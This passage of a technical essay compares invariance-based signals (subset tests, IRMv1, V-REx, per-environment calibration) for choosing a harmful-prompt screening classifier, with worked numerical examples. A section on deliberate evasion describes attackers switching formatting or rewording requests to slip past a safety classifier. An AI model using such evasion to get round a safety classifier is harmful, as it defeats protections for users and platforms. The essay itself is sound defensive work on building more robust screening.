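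A team can check two premises of the causal argument, at least informally. The first is that the environment does not act on the label Y directly, which fails if the environments are two public datasets with different definitions of harm. The second is that the inputs include the direct causes of Y. This fails when a prompt's harmfulness depends on earlier conversation turns that the classifier never receives. The relation between the prompt and its label can then vary between platforms for reasons that no feature captures.

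The environments must also differ in the right way. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of one dataset provide no useful variation, and that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance a team is looking for. According to Peters and colleagues, a split is safe if the variable behind it is not an effect of Y, for instance because it comes before Y in time. A team could therefore reasonably split prompts by the month users wrote them, but not by whether a moderator later suspended the account, because suspension is a consequence of harm.

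Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, apply the causal idea to prediction in new environments. They relax the covariate-shift assumption by requiring P(Y | X) to be stable for some subset of the features rather than all of them. They distinguish the assumption that this holds in all the training environments, which a team can test, from the assumption that it also holds in deployment, which a team can't test. Every signal computed from validation data depends on the second assumption.

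### The subset test

Peters and colleagues developed invariant causal prediction to find causes. Their faster method works as follows:

1. For every subset S of the features, including the empty one, fit a single model on the pooled data that predicts Y from S.
2. Compute the residuals, meaning Y minus the prediction, and test whether their mean and variance in each environment match those in the other environments. Reject S if the p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is below a chosen level α.
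3. Keep the features that belong to every subset the test did not reject.

One of their examples uses data on gene activity, some of it from cells in which experimenters had knocked out a gene. One gene's activity clearly varied more in the knockout data than in the ordinary data, so the test rejects the empty set. Once they condition on a second gene's activity, the difference is no longer significant, so the subset containing that gene passes.

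With probability at least 1 − α, step 3 keeps only features in S\*. This is because the test rejects S\* with probability at most α, and if it accepts S\*, the intersection of all accepted subsets can't contain anything outside S\*. The method may still miss some or all of the causes. With one environment, the test always accepts the empty set, so the intersection is empty. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, the method was conservative and usually failed to accept the true causes.

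The method fails when a team uses it to select between candidates A and B. If the team treats their answers as two features, the empty set passes because half of the text is harmful in both environments. The method then returns nothing, although A is invariant. A team with finished classifiers should skip step 3, test each classifier's output as a separate subset, and discard the classifiers that the test rejects.

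Whether instability is detected also depends on the test. For logistic regression, Peters and colleagues suggest comparing the mean residual in each environment. Fitted to the pooled data, B's predicted probability of harm is 85% for a text it flags and 15% for one it doesn't. In environment 1, flagged texts are harmful 5 percentage points more often than predicted and unflagged texts 5 points less often. In environment 2, these differences are reversed. They cancel within each environment, so the mean residual is zero in both and this test can't detect B's instability. Comparing the variance of the residuals would detect it, since the variance is 0.0925 in environment 1 and 0.1625 in environment 2.

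A more direct test compares the share of flags that are correct in each environment. With 2,500 flagged texts per environment, the difference between 90% and 80% is ten standard errors. With 50 per environment, it is 1.4 standard errors, and the test will usually fail to reject B. A team that treats every classifier the test fails to reject as invariant will therefore label more classifiers invariant when it has less data.

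The original search over feature subsets is impractical for most text classifiers. Twenty features already have more than a million subsets, and a language model has thousands of internal features.

### The IRMv1 penalty

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation Φ of the input on which one and the same classifier w is optimal in every environment. This is hard to compute, because checking a single Φ means solving an optimization problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler version, IRMv1. It lets Φ(x) be the model's whole score, makes w a single number that multiplies it, and fixes w at 1. The penalty for environment e is

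(dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²,

where Rₑ is the average loss in that environment. Training minimizes the sum of the losses plus λ times the sum of the penalties.

For a harmful-or-benign classifier, the score is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of harm. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* explains that if the derivative of the loss with respect to the scale of the logits is zero in an environment, no rescaling would lower the loss there. If the derivatives in two environments have opposite signs, the loss is lowest at a different scale in each.

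Candidate B is such a case. With a probability of 85% for each of its answers, its logits are plus or minus s = ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.735. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the derivative in an environment where B is right with frequency p is

s(0.85 − p).

This is −0.087 in environment 1 and +0.087 in environment 2, so the penalty is about 0.0075 in each. B is underconfident in environment 1, where the best multiplier for its logits is 1.27, and overconfident in environment 2, where it is 0.80. A gives each of its answers a probability of 75%, which matches its accuracy in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

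To use IRMv1 for selection, a team would compute the penalty on held-out examples from each environment and prefer classifiers with a low average. It should first rescale every candidate's logits on the pooled data, because otherwise the penalty reflects overconfidence as well as instability. If A assigned 90% probability to its answers but was still right 75% of the time, its penalty would be about 0.109 in each environment, 14 times B's, even though its answers would be just as invariant as before.

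A low penalty also doesn't show that a classifier is useful. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a representation that maps every input to zero has a penalty of zero. The loss term rules this out during training, but a selection rule needs an accuracy requirement to do the same. A has a lower training objective than B only if λ is above about 19, because B has the lower average loss. Kamath and colleagues showed that even an accurate model with a penalty of zero may rely on a shortcut.

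According to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), training methods built on this penalty often do no better than well-tuned ERM. That finding is about training classifiers, not choosing among ones already trained.

### The variance of losses

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) has a simpler penalty. *Risk Extrapolation* proposes training a model to minimize

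β Var(R₁, …, Rₘ) + Σₑ Rₑ,

where R₁ to Rₘ are the average losses in the m training environments and β sets the weight on making them equal. For selection, a team can compute the variance on held-out data and prefer a small one. B's logarithmic losses are 0.336 and 0.509, with a variance of 0.0075. It equals the IRMv1 penalty only because the example is symmetric. A's loss is 0.562 in both environments, so its variance is zero.

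V-REx is based on the idea that differences between known environments may show the direction of later, larger differences. A related method, MM-REx, makes the extrapolation explicit by giving some environments negative weight. B's error rate is 10% in environment 1 and 20% in environment 2. With a weight of 2 on environment 2 and −1 on environment 1, B's extrapolated error is 30%, worse than A's 25%. With weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the candidates tie. So B loses its advantage if deployment lies beyond environment 2 by more than half the distance between the two environments. This may be the most practical way for a team to use the difference in error rates, since it can then discuss how large a further shift is plausible.

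Equal losses are not the same as invariance, however, and the proofs in *Risk Extrapolation* connect the two by assuming, roughly, that all inputs are equally hard to predict. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) shows that methods based on equal losses can select the wrong features when some inputs are harder than others and the share of hard inputs differs between environments. The classifier described above, with accuracies of 88% and 67%, would look unstable by this measure although it is invariant. A team comparing short forum comments with long chatbot prompts should expect this problem.

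Wong and colleagues reweight the examples before comparing losses, so that the invariant features have the same distribution in each environment. They prove that this excludes unstable features in a linear regression model if there are more environments than unstable features and the environments differ enough. Reweighting is harder to apply to a finished classifier, because the team must first know or estimate which features are invariant and how common their values are.

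The reported benefits of V-REx also depend on how the experimenters chose its settings. On Colored MNIST, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that ERM classified 87.4% of training images and 17.1% of test images correctly, compared with 71.5% and 68.7% for V-REx. The paper notes that some results in this comparison came from tuning on the test environment. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, with settings chosen by held-out accuracy in the training environments, V-REx got 52.1% and ERM 52.0%. The two versions may differ in other ways, but the V-REx penalty seems able to lose its benefit when a team tunes it by held-out accuracy, the selection rule it is supposed to improve on.

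### Calibration in every environment

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 70% of the texts to which it gives a 70% probability of harm are harmful. Wald and colleagues propose checking this separately in each environment:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v, environment e) = v.

Their example is a classifier that gives a group of patients a 90% chance of being ill, when 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The classifier may look calibrated on the pooled patients, but a score of 90% means a different risk in each hospital.

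Calibration in every environment implies invariance, because the frequency at each score v is then v in all of them. An invariant classifier may still be uncalibrated, since it can be overconfident by the same amount everywhere. Wald and colleagues prove that a single correction of its scores calibrates it in all the training environments without raising its mean squared error in any of them.

They measure miscalibration by the expected calibration error, which groups examples into bins by the classifier's confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. B's error is 0.05 in each environment because its confidence is 85% while its accuracy is 90% in one and 80% in the other. Its error on the pooled data is zero, so a routine calibration check there would miss the instability. A's error is zero in both environments and on the pooled data.

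Unlike IRMv1 and V-REx, this signal was introduced with a selection rule. Wald and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the lowest average calibration error across environments, among those whose held-out accuracy is above a threshold set by the user. The threshold is necessary because a classifier that gives every text the same probability, equal to the prevalence, is perfectly calibrated but useless. In the running example, the rule picks A if the threshold is below 75%, and B if it is at least 75% but below B's accuracy of 85%.

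Wald and colleagues tested the signal on 300 models trained on Colored MNIST, 100 each with ERM, IRM and their own method, which penalises miscalibration in each environment. Average calibration error had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the test environment, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. This is good evidence that calibration error can detect reliance on colour, but the test conditions were favourable. The link between colour and label reverses in the test data by design, and the pool includes models whose training discouraged the use of colour. Models that share an architecture and training method and differ only in random seed are harder to rank.

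Wald and colleagues' theory requires more environments than most teams have. They prove that a linear classifier on normally distributed features cannot use the unstable features if it is calibrated in every training environment. The proof assumes that the environments are sufficiently varied and that there are more than twice as many of them as unstable features, so even one unstable feature needs at least three environments. It also assumes unlimited data, and they regard it as a motivation for their method rather than a full justification.

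Some of the gains they report may have little to do with stability. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, they corrected the scores of trained ERM models by fitting an increasing function to them. Average accuracy at the unseen hospital rose from 66.7% to 71.2%, whether they fitted the function to the pooled environments or minimized the error in the worst environment. An increasing function barely changes the order of the scores, so it improves accuracy mainly by moving the decision threshold. Fine-tuning with their calibration penalty raised accuracy further, to 75.8%. However, the original models varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 14 points) that the size of all these gains is uncertain.

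| Signal | Original purpose | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset test, applied to each answer | Finding causes | Usually not rejected | Rejected, with enough data and a suitable test |
| IRMv1 penalty, per environment | Training | 0 | 0.0075 |
| Variance of logarithmic losses | Training | 0 | 0.0075 |
| Average calibration error | Selection, correction of scores, and training | 0 | 0.05 |

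All four signals favour A because B is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Since they all reflect this same fact, they aren't four separate pieces of evidence.

### Planning for the worst case

Preferring A makes most sense for a team that wants to limit its losses in the worst environment it could meet. Arjovsky and colleagues write this aim as minimizing

max Rₑ(f) over all possible environments e,

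where "possible" includes environments that nobody has observed. This differs from choosing the classifier with the best result in its worst known environment. By that standard B still wins, with 80% against A's 75%. The case for A depends on conditions outside the range of the validation data.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that if the relation between Y and the invariant features also holds in deployment, a predictor that uses only those features has the lowest worst-case error over a wide class of possible distributions. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) examines how wide this class has to be. They require that every possible environment have a modified version, also possible, in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond the invariant feature. Their example is a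 photograph of a dog on grass. Someone could photograph the same dog in a studio, with the same lighting and an empty background, so a classifier that ignores backgrounds is the safest choice. If every possible photograph showed an animal in its natural habitat, the background would always help and ignoring it would be a mistake.

For A and B, the equivalent of the studio is an environment where formatting agrees with the label half of the time, by chance. No classifier that uses only these two cues can be right on more than 75% of texts there. A is right on 75% everywhere, so no such classifier has a better worst case. If the team is certain that formatting will always agree with the label between 80% and 90% of the time, B is better even in the worst case. The team can therefore use the worst case to choose between A and B only after deciding which environments are possible.

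### The break-even point

As before, A outperforms B only when B's formatting cue agrees with the label in less than 75% of deployment cases, so a slightly weaker cue is no reason to prefer A.

Suppose the team thinks q will be either 85%, as in the pooled validation data, or 10%, as in the test environment of Colored MNIST. If the probability that q is 10% is π, B's expected accuracy in percent is 85 − 75π, the same expression as for a share π of traffic with misleading formatting, so A has the higher expected accuracy once π exceeds about 13%. The risk is different because here the formatting changes everywhere at once, so B is either 10 points more accurate than A or 65 points less accurate.

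The break-even probability depends heavily on how bad the bad outcome is:

| B's accuracy in the bad case | Probability above which A has higher expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 70% | 67% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 50% (formatting is uninformative) | 29% |
| 10% (formatting is misleading) | 13% |

A is worth choosing only if the team is fairly confident of a mild decline or sees at least about a one-in-seven chance of a reversal.

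When no harmful shift comes, choosing A for its stability means more errors every day. At the prevalence used earlier, 400 harmful prompts in a million, A misses 100 of them and B, at its pooled accuracy, misses 60. A also flags about 250,000 harmless prompts, compared with 150,000 for B. In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) concedes that methods for new distributions aren't the obvious choice when deployment data come from the same process as the training data.

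The break-even probability changes again if only attackers adapt. They control how harmful prompts look, while ordinary users have no particular reason to change their formatting. The bad outcome might then raise B's missed-harm rate from 15% to 90% but leave its false-alarm rate at 15%. If the two rates matter equally, A has the lower expected loss once this outcome has a probability of about 27%. If the false-alarm rate matters ten times as much, like the weight that Kramár and colleagues gave to ordinary prompts relative to missed attacks, B is better even when the attack is certain, because A's extra false alarms outweigh all the harm that B lets through. A real team would move A's threshold before accepting this conclusion, but the calculation shows that choosing the more stable classifier can do more harm than the failure it prevents.

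Validation data can't determine π. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compare predictors' average performance in new environments when an unstable feature's relation to the outcome is chosen at random for each environment. If that relation averages zero, the invariant predictor does better on average than one that uses all the features. If it has a consistent direction, the invariant predictor is guaranteed to do better only if the relation varies enough between environments. Two validation environments provide very little evidence of how much it varies. A screening team may be able to estimate π better by considering how easily an attacker could change the cue. An attacker can rewrite a prompt's headings in seconds and leave the harmful request intact, which is a reason to set π higher for B than the 10-point difference between its validation scores would suggest.

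## Shortcuts that pass the invariance test

Suppose formatting had been right 85% of the time in both validation environments, instead of 90% in one and 80% in the other. Candidate B would then match A on every stability signal, with an IRMv1 penalty of zero, equal losses in both environments and no calibration error, and it would still be 10 points more accurate. But formatting would be no safer to rely on in deployment than before.

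### Shortcuts that every source shares

More examples from the same environments can't solve this problem. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a linear model in which environments differ only in how the label affects the shortcuts. They prove that if this effect is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. All the environments then have the same distribution of features and labels, so any set of features passes the invariance test.

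Environments that look different can share a shortcut. If a team split Piet and colleagues' jailbreak data by month, the benign prompts in every month would come from WildChat and the jailbreaks from other sources. Any feature that distinguishes WildChat from those sources could predict the label about equally well each month. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a shortcut can look invariant when the environments don't vary the right nuisance factors.

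Kamath and colleagues examine when invariance across some environments extends to unobserved ones. They index environments by a parameter θ, such as how often formatting matches the label, and consider how the distribution of inputs and labels depends on θ. If the dependence is only continuous, it can change direction outside the observed range, and even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. If it is analytic, which means so smooth that its values on any small interval determine it everywhere, almost any two environments are enough, provided there are finitely many possible inputs and labels. But two datasets in which formatting matches the label equally often have the same θ, so they count as one environment even if they differ in topic or date.

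### Cues that cancel out

Even when every shortcut varies, a combination of shortcuts can be stable. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show this in a model where the label y is +1 or −1 with fixed probabilities and produces two groups of features:

z_c ~ N(y μ_c, σ_c² I)

z_e ~ N(y μ_e, σ_e² I).

The invariant features z_c have the same mean and variance in every environment, while the mean and variance of the shortcut features z_e can change. The classifier receives an input x = f(z_c, z_e), from which both z_c and z_e can in principle be recovered.

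Suppose two formatting cues each have variance 1 and half of the texts are harmful. For harmful text, the first cue has a mean of 1 in environment 1 and 0.5 in environment 2, and the second has 0.5 and 1. The means for benign text are the negatives of these. Each cue alone is right 84% of the time in one environment and 69% in the other. In both environments, their sum has a variance of 2 and a mean of 1.5 for harmful text, so it is right about 86% of the time. A given score also implies the same probability of harm in both. The sum passes every test and is more accurate than A, but if both cues reverse in deployment, it will be right 14% of the time.

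The sum would fail the test in a third environment unless the two means added up to 1.5 there too. In general, a combination of shortcuts is stable only if its weights w satisfy w·μ_e = cσ_e² in every environment, for some constant c. Each environment adds one equation, and each shortcut dimension adds one unknown. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for linear f and unlimited data in each environment, IRM's best solution uses only the invariant features if and only if there are more environments than shortcut dimensions (setting aside degenerate cases). With too few environments, a solution that uses shortcuts has lower loss than one that uses only invariant features, and under some further conditions so does one that uses only shortcuts.

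This condition is hard to meet for text, which has many superficial features, when a team may have only five datasets. Failing to meet it is a bigger problem for training than for selection, because an optimizer can search for weights that cancel, while a short list of finished classifiers would contain such weights mostly by chance. Ordinary training also sometimes produces them. In the example above, logistic regression on the pooled data would give the two cues equal weight by symmetry.

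*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) reduces the required number of environments to two by also using variances. In the linear model, the invariant features vary equally in every environment. Subtracting one environment's within-class covariance matrix from the other's therefore cancels them and leaves only the shortcut directions, which the method removes. The method needs fewer environments but relies on an assumption about the variances. It finds no shortcut in the example above, where both cues have variance 1 in both environments. If the topics of harmful requests varied more on one platform than on another, it would treat topic as a shortcut. Wang and colleagues report that their methods consistently raised the worst-case accuracy of trained models on two image datasets, a text dataset and a tabular one, so the assumptions may hold well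 enough in some real data.

The nonlinear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only invariant features when a text's shortcut values fall inside balls around the training environments' averages, and otherwise uses all features, as ERM would. In high dimensions, nearly all the training data lie inside the balls. With 500 shortcut dimensions and a moderate ball size (ε = 1.5), at most about one training example in six million lies outside, so no realistic validation set would distinguish this classifier from an ideal one. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, nearly every text falls outside the balls. If the shortcuts reverse strongly enough there, the classifier can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

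The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but training may never produce one. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern in trained networks. They measured invariance by whether a second classifier could identify which environment a network's features came from, rather than by whether P(Y | f(X)) was stable. On Colored MNIST, most of the methods they tested made the training environments indistinguishable but not the new ones.

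### A zero penalty without invariance

Kamath and colleagues' counterexample to the IRMv1 penalty holds even with many environments and unlimited data. Meaning is the stronger cue and is right 90% of the time in every environment, while formatting is right 80% of the time in environment 1 and 75% in environment 2. The label is +1 for harmful text and −1 for benign text. The classifier outputs a when both cues indicate harm and b when only meaning does. It outputs −a when both cues indicate benign text and −b when only meaning does.

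With squared loss, the penalty is zero in an environment if the average of (f(X) − Y)·f(X) is zero there. If formatting is wrong with frequency β, this condition becomes

(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b.

Both sides are linear in β, so for the equation to hold at two values of β, the coefficients of β must be equal. This gives 0.8(b² − a²) = b − a, so either a = b or a + b = 1.25. If a = b, the solutions are the classifier that always outputs zero and the invariant classifier, which has a = b = 0.8. If a + b = 1.25, one solution is a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, and the other swaps the two values.

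The classifier with a = 0.956 and b = 0.294 uses formatting. It has a lower loss than the invariant classifier in both training environments, so a method that minimizes loss among classifiers with zero penalty selects it over the invariant one. The table compares the formatting-based classifier's outputs, converted to probabilities of harm, with the actual frequencies, including those in a test environment where formatting indicates the wrong label 90% of the time.

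| Cues | Estimated probability of harm | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Formatting reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both indicate harm | 98% | 97% | 96% | 50% |
| Only meaning indicates harm | 65% | 69% | 75% | 99% |

In both training environments, the estimate is too high when the cues agree and too low when they disagree. The penalty combines all scores into one number per environment, so the two errors cancel. Extra environments don't help, because a linear equation in β that holds at two values holds at all of them. In the reversed environment, this classifier's squared loss is 0.38, which is worse than 0.28 for ordinary training (ERM) and 0.18 for the invariant classifier.

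At a 50% threshold, all three classifiers classify by meaning, so all are right 90% of the time, even after the reversal. They differ at other thresholds. If the team flags a text only when the estimated probability of harm is at least 75%, the invariant classifier misses 10% of harmful text in every environment. The classifier with a = 0.956 flags a text only when both cues indicate harm, so it misses 28% of harmful text in environment 1, 32.5% in environment 2 and 91% after the reversal.

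A team can remove this failure by checking calibration in every environment, which compares the frequency of harm at each score separately. In the table, the difference between 69% and 75% reveals the problem if there are enough examples at that score. The failure also depends on the numbers. With the original accuracies of A and B, the invariant solution has the lowest loss of all the zero-penalty solutions. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST with the counterexample's numbers, IRMv1 no longer outperformed ERM but was not noticeably worse.

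### Too few examples to detect instability

IRM is "doubly underspecified", according to *Against All Likelihood* (2026), because training covers only some environments and has finitely many examples from each. The shortage of examples alone can hide B's instability. With n examples per environment, the standard error of the difference between its accuracies of 90% and 80% is

√(0.9 × 0.1/n + 0.8 × 0.2/n) = 0.5/√n.

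With 50 examples per environment, the 10-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors, and a test at the usual 5% level rejects B about 29% of the time. With 200, the gap is about 2.8 standard errors, and the test rejects B about 81% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 325 examples per environment. If the gap were half as large, it would take roughly four times as many examples to reach the same rejection rates.

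Ranking candidates by measured gap has the same weakness. A's true gap is zero, but its measured gap usually isn't. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, A's measured gap will be larger than B's about a third of the time with 50 examples per environment, and about 7% of the time with 200.

Correcting for the number of candidates protects a team that picks the highest score, but it makes shortcuts more likely to pass an invariance test. A team that tests 100 classifiers might use a significance level of 0.05% for each so that it rarely rejects an invariant one. With 200 examples per environment, this lowers its chance of rejecting B from 81% to about 26%.

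A safer procedure accepts a classifier only if the data rule out a gap above some limit. For a limit of 5 points with 95% confidence, A needs about 580 examples per environment, even if its measured gap is exactly zero. More labelled data therefore remove this failure, but if the team is comparing missed-harm rates, all of the roughly 580 examples per environment have to be harmful.

### Classifiers that ignore the text

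A classifier that gives every text the same probability of harm can pass the variance, IRMv1 and calibration checks, because its loss is equal in all environments with the same prevalence. If prevalence differed, its loss would vary and reveal the problem, but reweighting the environments to a common prevalence removes that variation.

Training can produce such a classifier. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports training models with IRMv1 on three classification tasks. With one optimization method, the loss was 0.69 on all three, in both training and testing. This is ln 2, the loss of a classifier that always answers 50%. A different optimization method gave lower training losses on all three tasks, so the collapse was partly due to optimization. Kamath and colleagues find that a strict zero-penalty requirement can also exclude the invariant classifier and leave only the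 constant zero if the measured frequencies in three environments deviate slightly from the true ones.

A rule that simply prefers small gaps would also favor partly uninformative classifiers. If B replaced half of its answers with coin flips, its accuracies would fall from 90% and 80% to 70% and 65%, but its gap would shrink from 10 points to 5.

An accuracy threshold like the one Wald and colleagues use helps little when harmful prompts are as rare as they are in real use. If 0.04% of prompts are harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99.96% of the time. Separate limits on the missed-harm and false-alarm rates rule out such a classifier.

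### Deliberate evasion

People who want their text to pass a classifier have a reason to find and change the cues it relies on. A cue may have been stable in every past source only because nobody had a reason to change it.

The version of B that is right 85% of the time in both environments misses 15% of harmful text. If a writer switches to the formatting of ordinary prompts, B flags that writer's harmful texts only as often as it flags benign ones, 15% of the time, and misses the other 85%. If a share w of harmful texts comes from such writers, B misses 15 + 70w percent of all harmful texts, which exceeds A's 25% once w is above about 14%. B's false-alarm rate stays at 15%.

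This shift depends on which classifier the team deploys. If the team chose A, attackers would have no reason to change their formatting and would target whatever A uses to recognize meaning. A harmful request has to convey what the writer wants, which limits how far its meaning can change, but its wording can change a lot, as in the classical Chinese requests that Ming and colleagues describe. Attackers can also switch tactics abruptly, which makes the smoothness assumption of Kamath and colleagues hard to defend here.

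Before choosing, a team can ask testers to attack each finalist classifier and treat the results as another environment. This covers only the tactics the testers think of. For other tactics, the team still has to judge which cues would be hard for attackers to change, and a cue's stability in past data is weak evidence of that.

### More varied environments

If the available environments share a shortcut, one obvious remedy is to collect more varied ones. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies how many domains a learner must sample to do well in a random new one. The number can be large. If a shortcut breaks in 10% of all possible environments, it will still hold in all five of five randomly chosen environments with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. To reduce that probability below 5%, a team needs 29 environments. This calculation assumes that the team's sources and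 its deployment are random draws from the same population, which is doubtful for public datasets that contain data copied from one another and more doubtful still for attackers.

A few well-chosen environments can do better than many random ones. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the fixed outputs of a small language model. They used three datasets (book reviews, news articles and film descriptions) and created shortcuts in three ways. One way was to insert words that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test environment. After the reversal, IRMv1 was 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate than ERM across all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, but its held-out accuracy was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower.

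This shows that IRMv1 can work on text under favourable conditions, since the experimenters knew the shortcut and made its strength vary. Grunenwald and colleagues also cite work by Dranker and colleagues on natural language inference, where IRM had limited benefit when the environments were a dataset's natural genres, but did better when the experimenters built environments that differed in a known bias.

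A screening team can build such an environment for any shortcut it can name. It could apply the same formatting templates at random to harmful and benign prompts, which would reduce B's accuracy there to 50% and expose its reliance on formatting. This removes the failure for formatting but not for shortcuts that nobody on the team has thought of, so the test now assumes that the team's list of shortcuts is complete.

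### Inferred environments

Some methods divide pooled data into environments automatically, looking for a split that makes shortcuts look unstable. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that pooled inputs and labels alone can't determine the right answer. Their example has the same numbers as A and B. Two different histories produce exactly the same pooled data:

- A's cue is always right 75% of the time, and B's is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
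- B's cue is always right 85% of the time, and A's is right 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

A method that uses only the pooled data must give the same answer for both histories, so it is wrong about one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that a similar ambiguity exists for pooled data in general. If the team had kept the environments separate, it could tell these two histories apart.

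Methods that infer environments therefore need some other assumption. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) starts from a trained reference model and finds the split of the data on which that model looks least invariant. The method therefore depends on what the reference model has learned, and it works best if that model relies on the shortcut alone. Lin and colleagues tested it on Colored MNIST and on a mirror-image version in which colour is invariant and shape is the shortcut. Its test accuracy was 67.2% on the first and 17.8% on the second, because it treated shape as invariant both times.

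Lin and colleagues propose using extra information about each example, such as its date or location, to restrict the possible splits. Without a restriction, an algorithm could make A look unstable by putting the texts A gets right in one group and the rest in another. For screening, the extra information might be who submitted a prompt or which tool produced it. Splitting on this information can reveal a shared shortcut if formatting is more predictive for some submitters than for others. If formatting is right 85% of the time in every subgroup, no such split will reveal the shortcut.

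### The 2026 learnability conditions

Zhou and colleagues give conditions under which environments identify the invariant features. In their linear model, it is generally enough for the differences between environments to cover every shortcut direction. With s shortcut dimensions, this requires at least s + 1 environments, the same number as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem. Fewer can be enough if the shortcuts have a simpler structure.

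They also estimate how much data is necessary. If every shortcut direction varies enough, the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where d is the number of feature dimensions, k the number of invariant ones, |E| the number of environments and γ a measure of how much the shortcuts differ between environments. Well below this number, no method can reliably recover the invariant features. Halving γ quadruples the requirement, while doubling the number of equally varied environments only halves it. A few very different sources can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

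Even with enough data, finding the invariant features may require an infeasible amount of computation. This result rests on an unproven assumption about how hard a related search problem is, and Zhou and colleagues present it as a worst case. It matters little to a team choosing among a hundred finished classifiers, because the team can test every one.

Their experiments support the emphasis on variety, with some complications. On synthetic data, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly selected from 20% to 100%. On Colored MNIST, moving from identical to very different environments raised IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84%, but ERM's also rose, from 54% to 76%. IRM was 7 points ahead even when the environments were identical and it had no differences to use, so part of its advantage must come from something other than variety. For CelebA and Waterbirds,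 the "high diversity" setting removed the bias shared by the environments, so the gains there may come from a weaker shortcut instead of a more varied one.

Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. If the typical range is small, they recommend collecting more diverse environments before collecting more examples. In the original example, A's correlation is 0.5 in both environments, while B's falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If formatting were instead right 85% of the time in both, B's correlation would be 0.7 in each and both ranges would be zero. The team could then tell that its environments are too similar to separate the candidates. To choose A, it would need another reason to expect formatting to change.

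## Useful features that fail the invariance test

An invariance test can also reject a feature that would have helped in deployment. Sometimes this happens because the environments differ in prevalence or in how people labelled the data. In other cases the feature's relation to the label really does vary, but never enough to make the feature harmful.

### Differences in prevalence

Suppose candidate A flags 75% of harmful requests and 25% of benign ones in two environments. Half of the requests are harmful in the first environment, and 1% are in the second.

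| | Half harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that A flags | 75% | 75% |
| Benign requests that A flags | 25% | 25% |
| All requests that A flags | 50% | 25.5% |
| Flags that are correct | 75% | 2.9% |
| Harmful share of unflagged requests | 25% | 0.3% |

In the second environment, 100 of the 10,000 requests are harmful. A flags 75 of these and 2,475 of the 9,900 benign requests. A fails the usual definition of invariance, a constant P(Y | f(X)), because the share of its flags that are correct falls from 75% to 2.9%. It meets a definition that requires a constant P(f(X) | Y) because it flags 75% of harmful requests and 25% of benign ones in both environments.

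The size of the fall follows from Bayes' theorem:

odds of harm given a flag = [P(flag | harmful) / P(flag | benign)] × odds of harm before the flag.

The ratio in brackets is 3 in both environments, but the odds before the flag fall from 1 to 1/99. If prevalence differs, only a feature that never errs can satisfy both definitions.

*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) gives a related proof that when prevalence differs between two environments, no informative transformation of the input can have both the same overall distribution and the same distribution within each class across them. For example, A's overall flagging rate falls from 50% to 25.5% even though its rate within each class stays the same.

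Several validation metrics don't reflect this change. A assigns a probability of 75% to each of its answers, and it is right on 75% of requests at any prevalence because it errs equally often on both classes. Its average loss is therefore the same in both environments, and its IRMv1 penalty is zero in both. Its calibration error is also zero if the team groups requests by A's confidence in its answer. If the team instead groups them by estimated probability of harm, it finds that only 2.9% of the requests A rates as 75% likely to be harmful are actually harmful in the second environment. The averages stay the same only because A's two error rates happen to be equal.

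The team can correct for prevalence by counting each harmful request in the second environment 50 times and each benign one about half a time, which gives the two classes equal weight. A's flags are then correct 75% of the time in both environments, so A passes. Candidate B still fails because its error rates differ between environments. Reweighting adds no information, so the estimate of A's missed-harm rate still rests on only 100 harmful requests.

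The correction makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't make A's flags more reliable in use. If 1% of live requests are harmful, the team should divide A's odds of harm by 99 and act on a flag only if missing a harmful request is at least 33 times as bad as stopping a benign one.

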